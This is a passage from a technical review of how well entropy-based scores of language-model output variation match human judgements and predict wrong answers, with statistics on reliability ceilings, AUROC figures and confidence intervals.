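With a reliability of 0.72, a metric that matched T perfectly would correlate at √0.72 = 0.85 with the panel's average. A correlation of 0.80 with this panel would therefore be close to the maximum, and a correlation of 0.60 would correspond to 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 with the average of an unlimited panel. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for Spearman's. Any error in the estimated reliability also affects the corrected correlation, so it should be reported alongside the uncorrected one.

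More raters raise the ceiling, with diminishing returns. If one rater has a reliability of 0.46, a panel of three reaches 0.72.

| Raters per prompt | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The reliability in this formula has to be that of the average the study uses. Wu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 for their similarity ratings, but this doesn't imply a ceiling of 0.85 for their study. Alpha describes agreement among single ratings, and their human scores average several of them, which would make the ceiling higher. They also calculated alpha after removing the highest and lowest rating of each pair, which makes the remaining ratings look more alike and the implied ceiling too high. If five people rated every pair at random, with ratings drawn from a normal curve,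 removing the two extremes would give an alpha of about 0.23 instead of about zero. Because these two effects are opposite, the published alpha alone doesn't determine the ceiling.

A more direct method is to have a second, equally large panel rate some of the same items and correlate the two sets of averages. The correlation estimates the reliability of one panel's average. Kamath and colleagues' figure of 0.98, from panels of nearly 30 people, implies a ceiling of about 0.99. Because the ceiling depends on the range of items as well as the raters, the repeated items should cover the same range as the full set.

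Entropy scores contain random error too, since another ten responses would give a different score. If the entropy score has a reliability of 0.80 and the panel's average has 0.72, the highest possible correlation is √(0.80 × 0.72) = 0.76. This limit applies when the raters read different responses from those that produced the score. If both use the same ten responses, an unusual sample affects both the score and the ratings, so their correlation can be higher. The raters should read the same responses if the study tests whether the score describes those ten responses, and a fresh sample if it tests whether the score describes how the model usually responds to the prompt.

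## How closely entropy has matched human judgements of variation

Automatic scores of how much a model's responses vary usually rank prompts roughly as people do. How close the match is depends on the prompts and on what researchers ask people to judge. Semantic entropy did better than the alternatives in one published comparison and worse than a simple sentence-embedding score in another.

### Similarity ratings from 2,976 people

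Wu and colleagues randomly assigned each of 100 prompts to one of three open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B, and sampled ten responses at that model's default temperature. Half of the prompts were reading questions and half came from real chatbot conversations, from which they removed coding questions, requests for more than 1,500 words and several other kinds of prompt. The responses averaged 53 tokens, so the results apply mainly to short answers to simple requests.

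People rated how similar two responses were in meaning. Wu and colleagues used these ratings to calculate a consistency score for each response, which is its average similarity to the other nine. They averaged the ten scores to get one for the prompt. They calculated the same averages from four automatic measures. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, BERTScore compares embeddings of individual words, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) compares embeddings of whole texts. They also tested semantic entropy and 16 scores based on the logits and probabilities of the tokens in a single response.

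For single responses, USE had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores of any existing measure, at 0.80. The highest token entropy in the response reached 0.75, and the average token entropy 0.71. The maximum may do better than the average because a response can contain just one token at which the model might have taken a different direction, and averaging hides that token's high entropy. The maximum also takes little compute because it needs only one response, but it requires token probabilities. A weighted combination of all 16 token scores reached 0.82.

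Wu and colleagues plot the correlation for semantic entropy but don't give its value. It must have been below 0.80 for single responses, because USE was the best existing measure, and it was also lower than USE's for whole prompts.

The comparison favoured USE, though, because the human and USE scores are both averages over pairs of responses, whereas two sets with the same entropy can have different pair averages. Semantic entropy in its usual form also gives one value per prompt, so it can't identify which of the ten responses differs from the rest.

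The grouping may have been poor as well. Wu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large-MNLI to judge entailment, and this model did badly in a later test. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) had three people label 55 pairs of problem-solving steps for entailment, then compared six models with the majority label. RoBERTa-large-MNLI matched that label on 47% of the pairs, while answering "no" every time would have matched it on 53%. Those pairs were probably harder to judge than answers to reading questions, but the result leaves open whether semantic entropy did worse than USE because of the entropy or because of the entailment model.

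### Reading questions and real prompts

The correlation of 0.80 covers both kinds of prompt, but the measures matched human ratings much more closely on one kind than on the other. The table gives Wu and colleagues' correlations for USE on pairs of responses, broken down by model and prompt type. It also gives the share of pairs, calculated from their counts, that they left out of the rating task because the two texts were identical.

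| Model | Identical pairs | USE, reading questions | USE, real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 48% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Llama | 44% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 11% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Over all pairs, the correlation for USE was 0.75, higher than for any model's real prompts. Mixing the two kinds of prompt probably raises the correlation, because a measure can score higher just by telling them apart. On real user prompts alone, the correlation is likely to be around 0.5 to 0.7.

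Identical responses may explain part of the difference in correlation between models. Wu and colleagues describe the correlations as covering all 4,500 pairs. If they do, they include the more than one third of pairs that contain the same text twice, which any similarity measure will correctly rank as the most similar. Gemma and Llama had far more of these pairs than Mistral, and higher correlations. But Mistral also wrote longer answers. It averaged 49 tokens on reading questions, compared with about 19 for the other two models, and 134 on real prompts, compared with 37 to 46. With only about 17 prompts of each kind per model, the study can't separate the effect of length from that of the model.

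Embedding scores and human ratings disagreed on some prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the consistency of Mistral's ten recipes for "a unique dessert" at 0.30, but the USE score was 0.63. Recipes for different desserts share a format and much of their vocabulary. For ten texts by Llama about introversion, the human rating was the higher of the two, at 0.77 compared with a USE score of 0.51. A strict entailment test would probably put every recipe in its own group, which roughly agrees with the human rating, but it would probably also separate the introversion texts, which people found much alike.

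### How firm these figures are

Wu and colleagues give two counts of the pairs that people rated, 2,938 and 756. The 14,880 ratings average about five per pair if the larger count is right and almost 20 if the smaller one is. The larger count is more likely to be right, because it equals the sum of the counts for the three models and the researchers aimed for at least five ratings per pair. They then dropped the highest and lowest rating of each pair, so a typical human score is probably the average of three ratings.

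The raters' alpha of 0.72 doesn't establish how reliable their average ratings are, so without a second panel it is hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.80 is poor or close to the highest any measure could achieve. Wu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that existing measures fall short of human judgement. They may be right, but noise in the ratings could also lower the correlation of a very good measure.

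The 0.82 for the combined token score needs more caution, because Wu and colleagues fitted its weights to the human scores. They used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the weights on 90% of the responses, testing them on the other 10%, and repeating this until they had tested every response. They describe dividing up responses and don't mention keeping the ten responses to a prompt together. If they divided the responses at random, then for each test response, about eight of the nine other responses to the same prompt were in the training data. Some of these would be word-for-word copies of the test response, with the same token scores and human score.

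The effect may be small, since 16 weights fitted to 900 responses leave little room for overfitting. Putting all ten responses to a prompt in the same fold would remove the problem. It would also test how well the score works on new prompts, which is what a user needs to know. The figures for USE and maximum token entropy aren't affected because neither measure needed fitting.

### Which model has more varied ideas

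Tan and colleagues asked three raters to compare the variety of ideas from three models: GPT-4o, and Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode. The models responded to 50 problems from MacGyver, a collection of practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. For each problem, the raters saw five full solutions from each model and, for every pair of models, chose the one with broader and more varied ideas. The raters made 450 judgements across 150 comparisons, and Tan and colleagues took the majority vote for each comparison.

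The paper describes the raters for this task only as three independent annotators and doesn't report how well they agreed. Agreement on related tasks was moderate. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 for the entailment labels, and when five people ranked 30 solutions by novelty, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.33 to 0.57.

Tan and colleagues compute an entropy score for each step of a solution and average the scores over all steps. The model writes ten candidates for the next step, software groups the candidates that imply each other, and the entropy over these groups is the score for that step. The most likely candidate is then added to the solution, and the process repeats until the solution is complete. They call this the greedy version. In their multi-path version, five solutions branch off at the first step, and the final score is the average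 over all five.

| Score | Kappa with the raters' majority |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, greedy | 0.56 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy, multi-path | 0.48 |
| Distinct-1 (share of different words) | 0.37 |
| Self-BLEU (word overlap between responses) | 0.35 |
| Distinct-2 (share of different word pairs) | 0.34 |

Semantic entropy agreed best with the raters, but its lead over cosine similarity is small. If both answers to a comparison were about equally common, a kappa of 0.56 means that the score matched the raters on 78% of comparisons, or 117 of 150, and a kappa of 0.48 or 0.49 means 111 or 112. The greedy version therefore matched the raters on only five or six more comparisons than the other two scores. Semantic entropy led the word-based scores by about 14 comparisons or more.

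Oddly, the greedy version did better than the multi-path one, even though the raters read solutions from the multi-path run. Tan and colleagues suggest that following several paths makes the models look more alike, but the difference is so small that chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The raters never saw the ten candidate steps used to compute the greedy score, so the kappa of 0.56 measures how well variation in single steps predicts the variety people see in whole solutions.

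The scores were also close to their maximum. With ten candidates, entropy can't exceed 2.30 nats, and the three models averaged between 2.02 and 2.08 over 300 MacGyver problems (assuming natural logarithms). That is about what eight equally likely groups would give, so the software counted most candidate steps as new ideas. Drawing more candidates or using a looser grouping rule would allow the models' scores to differ more.

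Tan and colleagues also report correlations of 0.23 to 0.48 between semantic entropy and the novelty of solutions. These are better read as agreement with a language-model judge than with people. In an appendix, they describe the novelty rankings as human, but the values match those they elsewhere attribute to the judge, except for their sign. The results also include Qwen, although none of the 30 solutions that people ranked came from it. The judge's ranking of those 30 solutions did correlate well with the human ranking, at 0.80.

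### Texts that people wrote to be varied or repetitive

In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) tested a different entropy-type score on a benchmark that Tevet and Berant published in 2021. People wrote the texts in its main parts. In two of these, McDiv_nuggets and ConTest, a crowd worker wrote five different continuations of a prompt, then picked one and paraphrased it five times. The benchmark labels the set of continuations high-diversity and the set of paraphrases low-diversity. The labels therefore reflect what the worker was trying to write, which may differ from how varied a reader would find the texts.

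Their score, Decan, uses a separate language model to measure how predictable the texts are from one another. The model reads the texts in sequence, and the software records how surprising the last text is given the earlier ones, in bits per byte. If the texts repeat each other, this conditional surprise, a, is low. Random characters would make it high, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiply it by a coherence term C:

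Decan = C × a, where C = 2^(−b).

Here b is the average surprise per byte when the model reads each text on its own, and a is averaged over many random orders of the texts. Decan avoids the difficulty of grouping responses because it uses no categories, but its value depends on which model reads the texts.

The table shows how accurately each score separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets in the full McDiv collection at the best possible threshold. Guessing would give about 0.5. Sentence-BERT is an embedding model, and distinct-n counts distinct words and phrases.

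| Score | Prompt continuations | Responses | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Decan | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Conditional surprise alone | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Distinct-n | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Sentence-BERT scored higher than Decan on all three tasks here and on all six in the other two parts. Distinct-n, which counts words, also scored slightly higher than Decan on responses and stories. But it fell to 0.51 on McDiv_nuggets, where Decan scored between 0.63 and 0.79, so Decan detects some variation in content that word counts miss.

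The order reversed when the label was the temperature used to generate the texts. On prompt continuations, conditional surprise alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with temperature, compared with 0.75 for Sentence-BERT. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, since raising the temperature directly raises the entropy of the model's output. Tan and colleagues cite the fact that semantic entropy rises with temperature as support for their score, but a score can rise with temperature and still be a poor measure of variation in content.

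Decan's accuracy is probably somewhat overstated, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose its formula after seeing results on the whole benchmark. They also found that workers tended to paraphrase dramatic endings, which are surprising in themselves. These endings raise the conditional surprise of the low-diversity sets and make them harder to tell from the high-diversity ones. The coherence term partly corrects for this, so some of its benefit may be specific to this benchmark.

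The coherence term doesn't fully solve the problem it was meant for, either. With Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, sets of random characters scored 0.05, as intended, and coherent texts of several kinds, such as recipes and poems, scored 0.19. But sets of scrambled texts scored 0.29, and sets that mixed coherent and incoherent texts scored 0.41. A person looking for a wide range of useful content would be unlikely to rank them in that order.

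Khoriaty and colleagues did not test semantic entropy. Its performance would depend almost entirely on how accurately the responses were grouped by meaning. Five paraphrases in one group have an entropy of 0 nats, and five different continuations in five groups have an entropy of 1.61 nats. With perfect grouping, the score would therefore separate sets of paraphrases from sets of different continuations whenever the workers had followed their instructions.

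### Whether models vary where people disagree

Other researchers have people do the same task as the model, then compare the spread of the people's answers with that of the model's. This tests whether models vary on the questions that divide people, but not whether a reader would find the model's responses varied.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes/no classification tasks from 14 political science papers, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. They labelled 100 texts per task themselves, working independently, and had 13 models apply the same written rules. They measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 when the models all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

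The models disagreed about three times as much on texts where the three people disagreed as on texts where they agreed. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models' average Gini impurity was 0.075 when the three people agreed and 0.250 when they did not. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. An 11–2 split among the models gives a Gini impurity of 0.26.

Three coders give only a rough idea of which texts are contentious. If 80% of all possible coders would answer "yes" to a text, three chosen at random would all agree 52% of the time. The group of texts without disagreement therefore probably includes some contentious ones, and the real contrast between the groups may be larger than the measured one.

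These figures describe how much models differ from one another, whereas output entropy describes how much a single model's responses vary. Nakamura and colleagues report that repeated runs of one model can also help identify ambiguous texts, though these runs vary in how informative they are. They also made small changes to the prompts and found that most models changed their labels more often on texts about which people had disagreed.

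Part of the human disagreement came from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task and labelled the same texts again, agreement among the three of them (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more. A comparison of entropy with human disagreement should therefore give people and models the same instructions, and its results will probably change if the instructions do.

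Kamath and colleagues studied repeated samples from single models, which is closer to output entropy. They gave eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 210 items that people had rated for likelihood from 0 to 100. One item asks how likely it is that someone with a flat bicycle tyre pumped air into it. They sampled each model 30 times per item and measured the spread of the ratings by differential entropy,

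h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx,

where f is the density of ratings at each point on the scale. Ratings spread evenly over the whole scale give 4.61, and ratings spread evenly over a single point give 0. A narrower spread gives a negative value, so these numbers aren't comparable with entropies over categories.

Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on all 210 items, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's. In a follow-up on 30 items, raising the temperature didn't make the models vary as much as people, because they often started to produce endless random tokens first. Asking them to adopt different personas had little effect. Pooling the ratings of all eight models brought the distributions closer to the human ones, though ratings from a second group of people were still much closer. Together with the results of Nakamura and colleagues, this suggests that ratings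 from several models may reflect human disagreement better than repeated samples from one.

A model whose answers vary less than people's could still vary most on the items where people vary most. If people's answers to three questions have entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 nats and the model's have 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the two sets of entropies rank the questions in the same order. Kamath and colleagues found some evidence that models respond to the same difficulties as people. Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning for items on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50, and the correlation was at least 0.30 for most of the other models.

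### When the two distributions match

Suppose 70 of 100 people answer "yes" to a question and 30 answer "no", and a model's sampled answers also split 70–30. If this held over many questions, it would be good evidence that the model can estimate how a group of people would answer, or find the questions on which they would disagree. Matching entropies would be weaker evidence, because a 30–70 split has the same entropy as a 70–30 split, 0.61 nats. Kamath and colleagues therefore compared the distributions directly, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the distance between a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split is 0.4.

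Even an exact match would not show that the model is unsure for the same reason that people disagree. Each of the 100 people might be certain and give the same answer every time, whereas the model changes its answer from one run to the next. To find out whether a model is less consistent than a person, researchers would have to ask each person the same question more than once and count how often their answers changed.

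For some uses, matching human variation isn't desirable. A model that classifies texts by written rules should usually give a text the same label each time. If 70% of people would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a model that always answers "yes" has an entropy of 0 and agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that reproduces the 70–30 split agrees only 58% of the time.

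## Predicting wrong answers, and the wrong answers a model repeats

When a question has only one right answer, people usually want to use output entropy to predict whether the model got it wrong. If ten responses to such a question disagree, some must be wrong, but the one the user receives may still be right. For example, a model might name the correct city seven times and other cities three times. Entropy predicts errors only if the model repeats itself more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

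Ideally, an answer that makes up 90% of a model's responses to a question is right 90% of the time, and one that makes up 40% is right 40% of the time. Ranking questions by entropy would then come close to ranking them by their risk of error. A model that has learned a popular misconception breaks this pattern, because it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. How well entropy predicts errors therefore depends on the kinds of errors a model makes.

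### The 2024 *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models: Llama 2 in three sizes, Falcon in two and Mistral 7B. They took 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary maths problems. Some questions came with passages, which they withheld because the models made too few errors with the passages included.

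Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for string entropy corrected for length. Its average for each model ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81, and the discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well.

Two other methods did about as well as string entropy. P(True), which shows the model its own answer among alternatives and asks whether that answer is true, scored 0.698 and improved with model size. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different set. These three methods were the main comparison for semantic entropy, although a University of Oxford press release (2024) described it as much better than all previous methods.

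The study also tested discrete semantic entropy on 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4, of which 45 were wrong. It separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, when the researchers discarded the 20% of claims that each method scored highest, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

### What people checked

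Nobody in this study rated how varied or uncertain the responses were. Farquhar and colleagues used human judgement to check the automatic entailment judgements and GPT-4's marking of the sentence-length answers against reference answers. The main paper describes both results in words, without the number of items or raters, and refers readers to its Supplementary Information for details. The researchers labelled the 150 biography claims by hand, so the result for those claims depends more directly on human judgement than the average of 0.790 does.

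GPT-4 was instructed to judge whether an answer meant the same as the expected one, not whether it was true. If a question has several valid answers but the reference lists only one, GPT-4 may mark a valid answer as wrong. Such questions also tend to produce varied responses, so incomplete references can make entropy look better at finding errors than it is. A person following the same instruction would make the same mistake, so agreement between that person and GPT-4 would not reveal it.

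### Newer models

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a rule that software could check, such as writing a sentence without digits. For each prompt, they drew five responses at temperature 0.7 and took the most common final answer as the model's answer. They call the entropy over the five final answers "answer instability". The table counts all 520 combinations of prompt and model.

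| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five responses agreed | 381 | 40 |
| At least one response differed | 38 | 61 |

The model was wrong in 9.5% of cases when all five responses agreed and in 62% when they did not. The accuracies Arana and colleagues report at different entropy thresholds imply that about half of the answers were wrong when one response in five differed, and about four fifths when the responses were more divided. This is good evidence that, on questions of these kinds, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong when its responses vary.

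The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is based on only about 14 errors, and its 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.77.

The results also differed by task, with an AUROC of 0.96 for the instructions with rules, 0.68 for maths and 0.66 for multiple choice. The 0.96 is less useful than it looks, because the response categories for that task were "follows the rule" and "breaks the rule". The researchers had to mark every response before they could calculate the entropy, so they already knew which responses were wrong.

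Arana and colleagues conclude that answer instability matches semantic entropy without grouping responses by meaning. But their version of semantic entropy also grouped final answers by exact match, so the comparison can't show whether grouping by meaning helps with free text. They also report that accuracy rose to 100% when they prompted the models again to reason step by step. That result is hard to believe without a replication, because it would mean the new prompt fixed all 101 errors, including those of GPT-4o mini, which had answered only 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

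*Semantic Energy* gives AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.77 for semantic entropy on two other models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B. The worst result is in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which collected 600 responses from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that right answers tended to have higher semantic entropy than wrong ones. This is weak evidence against semantic entropy, because the study pooled three kinds of question whose error rates differed by a factor of up to 37. If the kind with the fewest errors also produced the most varied answers, pooling could reverse the ranking even if wrong answers had higher entropy within each kind.

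Most of these figures are below 0.79, but it isn't clear that the newer models are the reason, because the studies also used different questions, sampling settings and marking rules. Post-training could plausibly lower the AUROC. Liu found that all the responses to a question fell into one category far more often after tuning. Such questions all have zero entropy, so entropy can't rank them. However, the six models in the 2024 study were also tuned for chat. Testing whether the AUROC has held would require running old and new models on the same questions with the same sampling and marking. None of the tested models dates from 2026, so 0.79 is a poor guide to the AUROC on a current model.

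### Other languages

Models make more mistakes in languages with less training data. When Datta and colleagues asked Llama 70B for the capital of Irion County, it gave the correct answer, "Mertzon", in English and German, but answered "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Harbor Beach" in Bengali. Across four models, accuracy on questions about capitals averaged 77% in English and about 28% in Bengali.

The AUROC of semantic entropy changed less than accuracy did. Datta and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the change in AUROC, ignoring the direction of each. For questions about capitals in Bengali, the ratio was 4.9, from a change of about 49 percentage points in accuracy and 0.10 in AUROC. On their other four sets of questions, the AUROC in Bengali differed from the English figure by 0.02 to 0.07.

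They conclude that error detectors are fairly robust across languages. This may be too generous, because accuracy can fall to zero, while an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A drop in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.65 would remove 40% of a detector's advantage over chance. Even so, the results give no sign that semantic entropy stops working in Bengali.

Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better than semantic entropy in all five languages, but they need labelled answers for training. When the researchers trained one type of classifier only on English, its average AUROC on factual questions was 25% to 38% lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English. Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, which is an advantage in languages where nobody has collected any.

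### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers "Sydney" every time. There is one response category with a frequency of 1, so the entropy is

H = −1 × ln 1 = 0.

If the model had answered "Canberra" ten times, the calculation would have been the same, because entropy depends only on how often each answer occurs.

A better entropy estimator can't distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one. The Miller–Madow and Chao–Shen corrections both return zero for ten identical responses. An estimator that always allows for unseen answers might return a positive number, but it would return the same number for ten responses of "Canberra" as for ten of "Sydney". Drawing 1,000 responses would measure the model's consistency more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the answer is correct. Token probabilities don't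 help either, since the model may be very likely to write "Sydney" even though it's wrong.

A model that gives a wrong answer 90% of the time will give it five times in a row in 59% of samples, so an error can look consistent when it isn't. Some of the 40 repeated errors that Arana and colleagues found may be of this kind, and more responses would have exposed them. With the responses they had, those 40 errors meant that no entropy score could have achieved an AUROC above 0.78 over all 520 cases. Even if the other 61 wrong answers had all ranked above every right answer, the 40 could only have tied with the 381 right answers on which all responses agreed, and would have ranked below the other 38 right answers.

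Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee factual accuracy, because it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. They set aside errors that a model learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward. In their view, these have different causes from confabulation and need separate treatment.

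### Semantic energy

Distinguishing between two unanimous sets of responses requires information besides the response counts. *Semantic Energy* proposes using the logits, because converting them into probabilities discards their overall level. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 22 and 20. Earlier research on other models found that logits tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data, so their level may indicate how familiar a question is.

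The method groups responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does. For a group C in a sample of n responses, it defines the uncertainty as

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ z̄(r), summed over the responses r in C,

where z̄(r) is the average logit of the tokens in response r. This equals the group's share of the responses times its average logit, with a minus sign. If all the responses to two questions agree, and the average logits are 20 and 15, the uncertainties are −20 and −15. The second answer counts as less certain, although both have a semantic entropy of zero.

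The paper compared the two scores on English trivia (TriviaQA) and short factual questions in Chinese (Chinese SimpleQA). The fourth column of the table gives the share of wrong answers among questions on which all responses agreed, and the last gives the AUROC of semantic energy on those questions. Semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.5 on them because its score is zero for every question.

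| Model and questions | Entropy, all questions | Energy, all questions | Wrong when all agree | Energy when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.72 | 0.76 | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 0.70 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE, Chinese | 0.77 | 0.80 | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE, English | 0.75 | 0.81 | 14% | 0.66 |

Consistent errors are common in these results, and their rate depends heavily on the model and the questions. When entropy was zero, the chance of error was 14% in one case and 44% in another. A user can't estimate the risk from the score alone, and has to check a sample of unanimous answers from their own use of the model for errors.

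Semantic energy recovers a little of the missing information. An AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 means it would rank many repeated errors as safer than right answers. Its theoretical basis is also weak, as the paper partly acknowledges. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged, so training doesn't directly make the level of the logits reflect what a model knows. The paper attributes any connection to side effects of initialisation and regularisation. The method also needs the raw logits, which a user can't recover from the log-probabilities that some commercial services return.

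### Many right answers

The opposite failure occurs when responses vary because many answers are right. If someone asks a model ten times to name a piece by Beethoven, it might name ten different pieces, all correct. The entropy would be 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten responses, and an error detector based on entropy would rank this question as the most likely to have been answered wrongly.

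A few such questions can do a lot of damage. Suppose that entropy has an AUROC of 0.79 on questions with one right answer. If open questions then supply a fifth of all the right answers, and these all have higher entropy than the wrong answers, the AUROC falls to

0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.63.

Most of the favourable evidence comes from tests that largely avoid this problem. School maths problems and multiple-choice questions have one correct answer, and trivia questions usually do too. Datta and colleagues list their restriction to questions with a single true answer as a limitation. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate uncertainty from a model's ignorance from uncertainty in the question, and they suggest that doing so would improve on entropy. The responses alone can't always show which kind is present, so someone has to judge whether a question has one right answer before treating a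 high score as a sign of error. The results for these question sets shouldn't be applied to requests for advice, ideas or recommendations.

### Arbitrary errors only

Farquhar and colleagues offered semantic entropy only for confabulations, errors that change with the random seed. In their post about the paper, they argue that "hallucination" has come to mean almost any way of being wrong, and that there is no reason to expect the same mechanism behind all of these errors. This is a fair reply to anyone who says a repeated misconception refutes their method.

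But the evidence doesn't fully support this defence. Nobody labelled which errors in the 2024 study were arbitrary, so the AUROC of 0.790 measures how well entropy finds errors of all kinds. Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on how well entropy finds confabulations, because consistent errors lower the figure. Consistent errors do lower it, but entropy detects answers that change with the random seed almost by definition. It would be more informative to test whether varied answers are usually wrong and whether most wrong answers vary.

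On the second point, the AUROC itself provides a limit. If a share c of the wrong answers have zero entropy, those answers can at best tie with right ones, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − c/2.

An average of 0.790 therefore means that all ten responses fell into one group for at most 42% of the wrong answers, on average across the 30 combinations. For the other 58% or more, the responses fell into at least two groups, which supports the conclusion that confabulations were a major category of error for those models.

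The balance looks different in the results of Arana and colleagues. If their AUROC of 0.963 for instructions with rules pools the four models, the same limit implies that at most 2 of the 30 errors on those prompts had zero entropy. For at least 38 of the 71 errors on maths and multiple-choice questions, the model must then have given the same wrong answer five times, so entropy missed more than half of them. This doesn't show that newer models repeat their mistakes more often, because five responses at temperature 0.7 will agree more often than ten at temperature 1.

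The restriction to arbitrary errors is also hard to apply, because a user who sees ten matching answers doesn't know whether the model has learned the fact or a misconception. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending the method by rephrasing questions or posing counterfactual scenarios, which could expose a wrong answer that depends on one wording. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital under every wording would still have an entropy of zero, and finding that error requires a source other than the model's own responses.

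## How much a small validation set can establish

Suppose a study finds a Spearman correlation of 0.60 between entropy and human ratings of variation. A second study of the same model and score would get a somewhat different number if it used different prompts, raters and sampled responses. A confidence interval shows how far the result could plausibly be from the true value. A method's coverage is the percentage of its intervals, over many studies, that contain the true value. For a method that produces 95% intervals, coverage should be 95%.

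### Few prompts, few raters, few responses

Using few prompts makes the estimated correlation imprecise. Using few responses per prompt or few ratings makes the scores less reliable, which lowers the measured correlation. For example, if reliability is 0.80 for entropy and 0.72 for the panel's average, a true correlation of 0.79 produces an expected measured correlation of 0.60. Rating ten times as many prompts would narrow the interval around 0.60 but wouldn't move it closer to 0.79. Drawing more responses per prompt or adding raters would raise the expected correlation but do little to narrow the interval.

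Having few raters also limits who the result applies to. Suppose people differ in how generously they use a scale from 0 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between their personal averages. The average rating from a panel of two then has a standard error of 0.35 points from this source alone, whether the panel rates 50 prompts or 5,000. Adding the same amount to all of a rater's scores doesn't affect Spearman's correlation, but the rater's own idea of what counts as "varied" does. In the sycophancy check by Klem and Peters, for example, an interval for kappa would describe how well the same two raters would agree on other responses, but not how well two different people would.

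### Why 50 prompts with ten responses are not 500 cases

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n,

where x is the model's expected score on a question and σ² is the variance of its score when it answers that question again. Extra answers shrink only the second term, whereas extra questions shrink both.

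In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions, Var(x), is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question, E[σ²], is 1/6. With 50 questions and ten answers each, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. Treating the 500 answers as independent would give 2.2 points, half the correct value. Unlimited answers to the same 50 questions would reduce the standard error only to 4.1 points, while one answer to each of 500 questions would reduce it to 2.2.

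The design effect, from survey statistics, expresses the same loss as a multiplier on the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. In this example, ρ is 1/3 and the design effect is 4, so the 500 answers carry as much information as 125 independent ones.

A correlation between entropy and ratings of whole sets has one data point per prompt, because the ten responses to a prompt produce a single entropy score. Fifty prompts therefore give 50 data points, however many responses are sampled for each prompt.

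Wu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.80 between their best existing measure and human ratings of 1,000 responses, without a confidence interval. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.77 to 0.82. But they came from only 100 prompts, and with 100 independent cases the interval would run from 0.70 to 0.87. The correct width is probably between these two, because responses to the same prompt are similar but not interchangeable.

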